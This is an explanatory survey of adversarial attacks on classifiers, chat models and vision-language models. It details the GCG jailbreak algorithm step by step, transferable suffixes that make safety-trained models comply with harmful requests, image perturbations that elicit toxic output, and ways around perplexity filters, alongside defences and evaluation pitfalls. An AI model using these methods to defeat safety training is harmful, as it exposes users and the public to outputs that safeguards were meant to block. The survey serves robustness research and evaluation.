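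Most of the attacks did much worse. TextFooler succeeded on 0.2% of texts in one spam dataset and 10.4% in one dataset of abusive posts. BERT-Attack succeeded on 2.2% and 56.8%, and needed over 4,000 queries per text in the spam dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates both to the missing scores and to the tasks, on which the classifiers were already very accurate. However, BERT-Attack succeeded on 90.3% of texts in one dataset of sensitive information.

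Many of the altered abusive posts that fooled the detector were not useful to an attacker because they had lost much of the abuse. Three annotators rated how well the altered texts preserved it, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (fully). BERT-Attack fooled the detector more often than TextFooler but preserved less of the abuse, averaging 0.35 compared with 0.87. A simple method based on ordinary users' tricks averaged 1.98.

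Chen and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to give an attacker confidence scores but not parameters. They argue that real attackers see only decisions, while developers testing their own model have full access. This is a good reason not to treat TextFooler's usual results as forecasts of misuse. But some public services do return scores. Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is, returned them when researchers attacked it in 2017.

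### Newer models

All the success rates above are for BERT, its relatives or older networks. Li and colleagues also attacked a larger version of BERT, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 98.2% to 12.4%, so the extra size gave it little protection. But both versions are tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about a modern language model instructed to label reviews.

Researchers are still developing attacks on text classifiers. Singh's 2026 attack uses genetic search with word embeddings, much like the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates altered texts without querying the target and tests them on four of the five Advbench tasks, which makes its setting more realistic. But it measures their quality with a sentence encoder, a fluency score and a grammatical error count, so people still need to check its success rate, as with the older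 attacks.

Language models may also have made these attacks more convincing. In the blog post *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi notes that the human study predates the recent surge in these models, whose fluent writing may arouse less suspicion. Participants in the study judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but that share might be lower if an attacker had a modern model rewrite the whole message. A fluent rewrite can be invalid, though, because the model can change the meaning, for example by turning a negative review into a positive one.

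## Searching for tokens that control a language model's output

A text classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then picks one. An attacker who wants the model to produce a particular phrase searches for input tokens that make that phrase more probable.

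The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the target is "good morning". If the model assigns "good" a probability of 0.10 as the first word and "morning" a probability of 0.40 after "good", the phrase's probability is 0.04. The loss is −ln 0.04, or 3.22. The attack is targeted, so the attacker wants to lower the loss.

These attacks usually leave the request unchanged and add a separate block of tokens before or after it. The added tokens can be anything, whereas a word-substitution attack has to keep the meaning of the text it alters.

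### From universal triggers to AutoPrompt

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short token sequences that cause the same error when added to any input, much like a universal perturbation for images. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of inputs. At each position, from left to right, it then uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements, tests them on the model and keeps the best few sequences. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step along the gradient and jumping to the nearest real token, but that converged more slowly.

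Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search excluded words that express sentiment. In a second task, where a model classifies how two sentences are related, one added word made it predict "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. The most effective words often appeared in contradictions in the training data, so a universal trigger can expose a shortcut that a model has learned.

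No trigger can make a good language model write one exact text for every user input, because the output also depends on that input. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for triggers that produce a type of content, racist statements, and found that thirty handwritten examples were enough to define it. A six-token trigger made GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write an explicitly racist statement in 63% of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large.

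A year later, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search to measure factual knowledge in language models. Models such as BERT can fill in a blank in a sentence, but whether they supply the right fact depends on the wording. AutoPrompt searches for added tokens that make the right answers more probable. At each step it takes one position, estimates the effect of every possible swap there, runs the model on the *k* most promising ones and keeps the best. Its prompts produced the right fact 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts. The prompts often make no sense to a reader, but on film reviews one of them gave a relative of BERT 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt.

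### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known token attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They aimed it at chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their target was the opening of an answer that agrees to the request, since a model that starts this way often carries on. The algorithm itself works with any target phrase:

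1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token choice at each position the attacker controls.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Draw 512 single swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered texts and compute the exact loss for each.
5. Keep the text with the lowest loss and start again from there.

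Suppose a toy model's vocabulary has only five words, "good", "morning", "tea", "cold" and "moon". The target is "good morning", and the attacker controls two words at the end of the input, currently "tea moon". The phrase has a probability of 0.04, as above, and the loss is 3.22. The gradient gives these estimated changes in the loss for each swap:

| Position | good | morning | tea | cold | moon |
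|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, now "tea" | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Second, now "moon" | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |

With a shortlist of two words per position, the attack considers "good" and "morning" for the first position and "morning" and "tea" for the second. It draws three of these four swaps and runs the model on each:

| Altered text | Estimated change in loss | Probability of "good morning" | Exact loss |
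|---|---|---|---|
| good moon | −0.9 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| tea morning | −1.1 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| tea tea | −0.5 | 0.08 | 2.53 |

The attack keeps "tea tea". The swap with the best gradient score, "tea morning", would have raised the loss. If the attack had drawn only that swap, it would still have kept "tea morning", because GCG compares the new texts with each other and not with the current one. The loss can therefore go up between steps, so it makes sense to save the text with the lowest loss from the whole run.

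The toy attacker could try all 25 two-word texts. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 possible texts and about 600,000 possible swaps at each step. The shortlists reduce the swaps to 5,120, and GCG tests about a tenth of them.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps to find about 20 tokens. At 512 evaluations per step, that is 256,000 runs of the model, plus 500 gradient computations. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average film review, less than half a percent as many. But the number of evaluations is a crude measure of computation, since one run of a large model can take far more computation than one run of a small one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, including those used by any helper model that proposes texts and any model that judges the answers. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two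 operations per parameter for each token it reads. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token input, the 256,000 evaluations take about 3.6 × 10^17 operations.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt uses all of a step's evaluations on one position chosen in advance, while GCG spreads them over every position. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tested how many of 100 exact strings each could make a model write. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt wastes a step when its chosen position has no good swap. Two other methods, which search over continuous values and then convert them to tokens, produced none of the strings.

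The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt was much smaller when the model only had to comply with a request. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests and AutoPrompt on 95%. Requiring an exact string is therefore a better test of the search method, although real misuse seldom depends on the exact wording of an answer.

GCG can also compute one suffix for many requests and several models by adding up the losses for all of them. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the requests so far. A suffix computed on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 new ones.

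### Why the gradient is a weak guide

GCG's gradient estimate, like HotFlip's, is reliable only for swaps between tokens with similar embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that AutoPrompt and GCG make up for the errors by testing many candidates.

*Faster-GCG* (2024) measured how large the errors are. Every ten steps of a GCG run, it ranked 64 shortlisted tokens by their gradient and by the exact loss. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A token's gradient rank within the shortlist therefore seems to mean almost nothing. But all 64 tokens had already ranked highest in the whole vocabulary, so the shortlist as a whole could still be much better than a random one.

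*ADAPT* (2026) used GCG's gradient estimate for a harmless purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The tokens with the best gradients included more than their share of the swaps that helped. But helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the middle of the ranking, so choosing tokens by gradient would miss many of them.

### Comparing guided swaps with random ones

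Replacing tokens at random also disturbs a language model, so an evaluator needs to know how much more damage an attack does. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*, using 300 Wikipedia passages and six small models. Their untargeted attack tried to raise the model's average loss per token on the passage. At randomly chosen positions, it tested the 50 tokens predicted from the gradient to raise the loss most, and kept the most damaging one if it did raise the loss. The control put a random token in each position the attack changed.

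| Model | 5% of tokens, guided | 5%, random | 30% of tokens, guided | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The guided swaps did more damage than the random ones on all six models. GPT-2's loss on the unaltered passages was 3.92. When up to 30% of tokens could be swapped, random swaps raised it by 4.60 and guided ones by 7.11, so random swaps raised it about 65% as much. Some of the rise occurs because the new tokens are hard to predict. The two methods were closer in how much they changed what GPT-2 wrote next, with random swaps scoring 0.57 and guided ones 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different).

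Part of the remaining gap arises because the attack could test 50 tokens at each position and the control only one. When Chan and colleagues let the attack test only the token ranked highest by the gradient, GPT-2's loss was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random swaps. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. The comparison isn't exact, since an attack with one candidate makes no change if that candidate doesn't raise the loss, and so probably makes fewer changes overall. Still, most of the attack's advantage seems to come from testing many tokens. A control that tested 50 random tokens at each position would show how much the gradient contributes.

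If GCG needs only a rough shortlist, a rough gradient should do. Ciosek and colleagues, whose predicted gradients also sped up attacks on embeddings, tried them in GCG and left the exact testing unchanged. On 320 harmful requests, the success rates were very similar:

| Model | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

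None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Across this set and a second one, predicting the gradient gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second wherever the attack worked. The linear formula used for prediction must first be fitted to each model, here with 16,640 example suffixes, so it saves time only over many attacks. The runs were also short, at 25 steps instead of 500, so the low success rates are a poor guide to what full-length GCG could do.

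Ciosek and colleagues also tried, as a control, filling the whole suffix with random tokens without testing any candidates. This succeeded on 5.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% of requests to Llama-2-7B. The result shows that the search matters, but not how well GCG would do with random shortlists.

### Where the tokens go

Most GCG studies put the tokens after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also tested the attack with the tokens before the request, using 100 harmful requests and five models with about 7 billion parameters each.

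| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is always better. With 100 requests per model, only the gaps for Qwen2.5 and Mistral are too large to attribute easily to chance. Wallace and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2019. They had computed one trigger for the start of a paragraph, but moving it to the end raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%.

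Eddoubi and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the same tokens worked in either position. For Vicuna, this raised the success rate of tokens computed for the front from 83% to 99%. They correctly conclude that testing one position underestimates the risk, but any second try can only raise a success rate. To show that position matters more than the extra try, they would have needed to compare moving the tokens with trying different tokens in the original position.

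### Whether the tokens work on other models

GCG drew the most attention for its success on commercial models whose parameters the attackers couldn't see. Zou and colleagues computed a suffix using four open models and tried it on 388 harmful requests. It worked on 47.4% of them with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0%.

The higher figures people often quote come from counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. By that measure, the paper's table gives 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, while its text gives 87.9% and 53.6%. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the source models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They found that transfer improved during the first half of a run and then got worse, probably because the suffix had begun to depend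 on quirks of the source models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer more widely, on 13 open models. They computed three suffixes on each of three sets of source models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, all of which had been safety-trained using comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers were generally easier to attack, though some of them also resisted.

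Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Computing suffixes directly on a well-trained model did not always help either. Those computed on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant models, but they don't rule out that such suffixes exist.

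Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues' scoring, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", so even a nonsensical answer can count as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that such phrase matching greatly overstated GCG's success compared with using a language model to judge what the answers meant. Meade and colleagues used a safety classifier, which avoids most of this problem.

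Later studies suggest that transfer depends heavily on the target model. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried tokens from each of their models on the others, the success rate was at most 1% on Llama 2 and between 52% and 73% on Vicuna, counting either position. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen2.5 than suffixes from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Within a single model, some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but succeeded on others.

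An evaluator therefore can't infer much about one model from a suffix's success on another. The open models in these studies are also small by today's standards, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks* found that GCG succeeded less often as models got larger.

### Why the tokens are gibberish, and easy to detect

GCG's loss measures only how probable the target phrase is, so the search doesn't favour readable text. Almost all of the 10^89 or so possible suffixes are nonsense, and some of them work better than sensible text would. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a children's story. With the real preceding text as input, the model's loss on the next few words was 11.55. GCG found a string of word fragments that lowered it to 10.11.

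Software can easily detect this nonsense, because a language model can measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, GPT-2's average loss rose from 3.92 on ordinary passages, a perplexity of about 50, to 8.52 after the random swaps at the 30% setting, a perplexity of about 5,000. A filter can block any message that contains a stretch of text above a chosen perplexity.

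*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) says that irregular triggers "can be easily detected using simple heuristics", and searches for natural-sounding ones instead. Chat services have a reason to filter out hard-to-predict text, since the attacker types the suffix and there may be no one else to notice it. The threshold must be set carefully, because computer code, serial numbers and badly misspelled messages can also be hard to predict, and a strict filter would block some of them. A filter that detects most ordinary GCG suffixes may still fail against an adaptive attack.

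## Attacking one model through its images and through its text

Some models take both images and text as input, so an evaluator can attack the same language model through pixels and through tokens and compare the results. When the attacker has white-box access, attacking through pixels has usually been much easier. Pixels have less of an advantage when an attack computed on one model has to work on another.

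### How gradients get from the answer to the pixels

Most of these models join an image network, called a vision encoder, to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Many models use the encoder from CLIP, a system trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. A projector, often a small network, converts each list to the length of a token embedding. The language model then processes the converted lists alongside the embeddings of the text tokens.

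A model looks up a text token's embedding in a fixed table, but it computes an image's embeddings from the pixels, so small changes to the pixels can move them smoothly in many directions. Every step of that computation has a gradient. Suppose raising one pixel by 0.01 raises an encoder output by 0.02, which the projector turns into a rise of 0.06 in one embedding value. If the loss for the target phrase falls by 4 per unit of that value, it falls by 0.24. The gradient at the pixel is 2 × 3 × (−4) = −24. In a real network, the gradient is the sum of such products over every path from the pixel to the answer, and PGD can use these gradients to adjust all the pixels at once.

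The attacker also has far more inputs to choose from in an image attack than in a text attack. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 10^134 possible blocks of 30 tokens. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine options for each value, which gives about 10^143,600 possible images.

### The 2023 comparison

Carlini and colleagues began their 2023 study with text attacks on three models. GPT-2 had no chat or safety training, LLaMA had chat training only, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful answers. They tried to make each model write a toxic phrase of one to three tokens in reply to an otherwise harmless conversation, and judged success by searching the answer for the toxic word.

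The attacker could add 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. In both cases the chat software inserted its own marker before the model's answer, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens of the prompt. This made the task harder than in earlier work, where the attacker's text came immediately before the answer.

Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods. ARCA changes one token at a time, using gradients to pick candidates. GBDA adjusts continuous token probabilities at each position, then samples tokens from them.

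| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | GBDA, before | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Carlini and colleagues describe both methods as largely ineffective, which fits the Vicuna results but not ARCA's 84% on GPT-2. Some of the few successes on Vicuna are also doubtful. In one, the model swore at the user and then wrote that it was joking.

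The low success rate in the Vicuna row could mean that safety training works against these attacks or that the search is poor. To check the search methods, Carlini and colleagues tested them on problems that they knew had a solution.

### Attacks that the optimizers missed

To build these problems, Carlini and colleagues put many short token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, they tried every possible sequence, or a million random ones if there were too many, and recorded the next token GPT-2 produced. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", it may close the bracket instead. The researchers picked rare outputs like this, with a frequency of about one in a million, and tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any sequence that produced the same output. The target outputs were harmless because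 the aim was to test the search.

The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the problem. Carlini and colleagues then made the problems easier by allowing up to ten times as many tokens.

| Tokens the attacker could change | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
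| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, because the test included only problems that brute force had already solved. This doesn't make it a practical attack. The important result is that ARCA, the better optimizer, missed almost nine in ten solutions that were known to exist.

If ARCA also found only 11.1% of the existing solutions on Vicuna, its 8% success rate there would mean that about 72% of the conversations had a solution. The 72% is only an illustration, because the 11.1% comes from a test with a different model and different targets. Still, a failed token attack is evidence of robustness only if the evaluator has shown that the attack usually succeeds when a solution exists.

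### The same goal, through an image

Carlini and colleagues then used PGD on images to make models output toxic phrases. They attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, all open models that accept images as input. The attack succeeded every time, within 500 steps.

| Model | Success rate | Average L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| Mini GPT-4, instruction-trained | 100% | 2.51 |
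| Mini GPT-4, also trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

Mini GPT-4 gives the closest comparison between image and text attacks because it feeds image embeddings into Vicuna, which was not retrained. The best text attack on Vicuna succeeded 8% of the time, while the image attack on Mini GPT-4 succeeded 100% of the time.

The image attack started from random noise instead of a photograph and had no real perturbation budget, so the small L2 sizes don't show how much an attacker would have to change an ordinary picture. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the sizes in the table differ by a factor of only three to five.

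From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimizer would also get past safety training. The images had shown that some embeddings make the language model misbehave, and the brute-force test had shown that text optimizers miss solutions. This evidence was not conclusive, because an image can produce embeddings that no sequence of words has. But later in 2023, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna, as reported above, so ARCA's 8% success rate had not shown that the model was robust.

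### Changing what a model sees

Getting a model to write a chosen phrase is easier than getting it to respond as if the image showed something else. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) cites earlier work in which a perturbation budget of 4/255 made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time but did not make it consistently assert a false fact. If the attacker optimizes the image for one question, the model may still describe the original image when the user asks a different question.

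Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the whole content of an image, for instance by making a model recognize a cat in a picture of a dog. Their attack resizes the cat picture to match the dog picture, so that corresponding embeddings sent to the language model come from the same place in both. It then adjusts the dog picture's pixels until its embeddings point in nearly the same directions as the cat picture's, which both adds the cat and removes the dog. The attack doesn't use the model's written answer.

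The experiments used 469 pairs of photographs and two open models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. An attack counted as a full replacement only if the model named the new object, answered that it was present, and answered that the original object was absent. The model answered each question in a separate conversation, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL, full replacement | Qwen3-VL, says new object is present | Qwen2.5-VL, full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, says new object is present |
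|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

A budget of 1/255 lets each value in an ordinary image file change by at most one level, the smallest change possible. At this budget, the attack almost never achieved a full replacement on photographs, but it did so on 35.9% of 128 pairs of short videos. At 2/255, the video figure rose to 63.3%. Zhang and colleagues don't know why video was so much easier. The number of frames made little difference, but the videos came from a different dataset, which may account for some of the gap.

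Many failed attacks still misled the model. At 4/255, 42.4% of the photographs fell into a middle group where Qwen3-VL confirmed the new object but either didn't name it as the main one or still reported the original. Its descriptions often blended the two pictures. After an attack that replaced a cat video with one about sauce, it described someone pouring a creamy liquid in a kitchen with the bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video, a scene that a reader would have no reason to find suspicious.

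Even the full-replacement rates may be too low. When Zhang and colleagues matched only the three sets of embeddings that Qwen3-VL adds in its early layers, and not the main set at its input, success at 4/255 rose from 38.2% to 50.1%. The rates for confirming the new object may be a little too high, because Qwen3-VL also confirmed the new object in 8% to 12% of photographs after a different attack that hardly ever made it name that object.

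For comparison, they ran PGD on the model's written answer. Its full-replacement rate stayed at about 24% for budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They attribute this to the attack's objective, which rewards the new object's name but does nothing to remove the old object. The attack also stopped as soon as the model predicted the new name, so it may have left much of the larger budgets unused.

Zhang and colleagues say they measured how hard it is to change what a model sees, not how hard it is to mount a usable attack. The attacker had white-box access, and they didn't test whether the images worked on other models or still worked after compression or resizing. They saved each image losslessly at the model's exact input size. They also didn't check the judge against human ratings, and their attack failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5 within the 500 steps allowed. The results therefore apply mainly to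 an attacker who can send exact files to a model whose parameters are public.

### Whether image attacks work on other models

An attacker without access to a model's parameters needs an image that transfers, meaning one computed on other models that also works on the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used more than 40 open models to look for images that would make models answer harmful requests. An optimized image always worked on the model it was computed on but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Computing one image on eight models at once didn't help it transfer either.

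Adversarial images did transfer between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical parameters and one had some additional training data, the image partly transferred. An image computed on eight very similar models was almost fully effective on a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues found no images that transferred more widely, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

Text attacks transferred better than image attacks on the same family of models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used GCG to compute a suffix on two models at a time, then tested it on 14 others without any image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target, and were often higher when the target used the same language model as the source.

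They attribute the difference to the models sharing inputs but not internal representations. Suppose one model represents an input internally as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while another represents it as (1, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3. An attack that subtracts 2 from the first internal number changes the first model's output to 1 but leaves the second model's at 3. An attack on the shared input would have affected both equally. Their mathematical analysis assumes that the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's. An internal change then typically affects the second model √(2/(πH)) times as strongly as the first, where H is the length of the representation. For 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the second model as to harm it.

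Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like an internal change because each model's projector translates it differently. But pixels are also a shared input, and pixel attacks do transfer between image classifiers, so the theory depends on the projector being what prevents transfer. In support of this, they found that the models' image representations were dissimilar just after the projector, and that attacks computed directly at that point did transfer.

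More recent attacks show that the attacker's goal also matters, since making a model describe a different picture transfers far better than making it ignore its safety training. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% for its attack on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs per model. Another attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants.

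A likely reason is that different vision encoders learn similar ways to represent what a picture shows. The attacker can compute the image on a public encoder such as CLIP and rely on the target's encoder being similar. This usually takes a larger perturbation budget, typically 8/255 to 16/255 according to Zhang and colleagues. They also point out that the usual scoring measures how closely the answer matches the new picture, so an answer that still mentions the original can count as a success. The transfer rates above therefore aren't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' full-replacement rates.

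### Defences at 1, 2 and 4/255

Most defences try to protect the vision encoder, which makes sense because an attacker may need only the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, presents an attack that computes gradients through the encoder alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, retrained CLIP's encoder on images altered by PGD. The training keeps each altered image's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. It also pulls the altered image's embedding towards the correct caption and away from the most similar wrong one. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

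*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP without changing its encoders. It adds small networks that use the text labels to adjust how CLIP processes the image, and then use the image to adjust the labels. It combines the results from 32 randomly altered copies of each image. The method only classifies images, so the paper provides little evidence about models that write text.

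| Model and task | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with Liu and colleagues' defence, pet breeds | 85.0% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| CLIP with Liu and colleagues' defence, textures | 44.9% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 31.9% |
| Undefended LLaVA, questions about images | 55.3% | not tested | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA with Wang and colleagues' encoder, questions about images | 47.5% | not tested | 30.1% | 24.5% |

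The new encoder made LLaVA much harder to attack, but attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 still cut the model's accuracy by about half. LLaVA also answered fewer questions correctly without an attack when it used the new encoder. The new encoder beat the best earlier one by only about one percentage point at either budget.

The CLIP classifier's apparently better results drop considerably under stronger attacks. On a version trained with 16 examples per label, accuracy on pet breeds at 1/255 fell from 85.2% with one run of PGD to 54.9% with eight runs. In another test, Liu and colleagues averaged the gradient over several random copies of the image at each step, and accuracy on textures fell to 28.7% at 1/255. That is lower than the 31.9% in the table at 4/255, a budget four times as large.

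Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, got better results for LLaVA by starting with an encoder that other researchers had trained at very large scale on altered images and captions from the web. They measured captions with CIDEr, which scores similarity to captions written by people. Without an attack, undefended LLaVA averaged 100.3 across two caption datasets. Under attack at 4/255, it fell to 9.6, while LLaVA scored 81.5 with the new encoder and 55.0 with FARE, an earlier robust encoder. Wang and colleagues report only 30.6 for FARE on the same datasets at the same budget, but they trained it on different images and used a different attack, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

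Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on altered images, but this did not help when the model used its standard encoder. Its caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under their strongest attack at 8/255. The same training gave a small improvement when the encoder was already robust.

Adding random noise to each image before an undefended model processed it raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This defence needs little computation and no retraining. It still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but it failed against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access.

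## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test images correctly, and 80 of them have an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds one for only 45 images, the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 55%, although the true figure is 20%. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. Adding a second attack can lower the reported figure but never raise it, because an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

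### When the gradient disappears

Gradient masking is a common reason for a misleading result. The gradients become useless to the attack while the model stays vulnerable. This is easy to produce. Suppose a network gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 1 for three labels, the first of which is correct. The correct label leads by a margin of 2, which gives it a probability of 0.867 and a loss of 0.143. The loss rises at a rate of 0.117 per unit increase in the second logit, so PGD has a usable gradient.

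Suppose the developer multiplies every logit by 100. The margin becomes 200, and the second label's probability should be about e^−200, or 10^−87. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds both this probability and the third label's to zero. The correct label's probability becomes exactly 1, and the loss and every entry of its gradient become exactly 0. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. A random starting point helps only if the margin there was about 1 or less before the multiplication.

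Multiplying the logits does not move the decision boundary, because the label changes where the two highest logits are equal, and equal logits stay equal after multiplication. Seven small steps that each cut the original margin by 0.3 would take it from 2 to −0.1 and flip the label in both the original and the scaled model. To find those steps, the evaluator can divide the logits by 100 before computing the loss, or use the margin itself as the loss, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

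Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in text classifiers, where it also disrupts attacks that use no gradients. PWWS and TextFooler, for example, rely on drops in the correct label's probability. If the model is almost 100% confident on every text, these drops are too small and noisy to guide the search.

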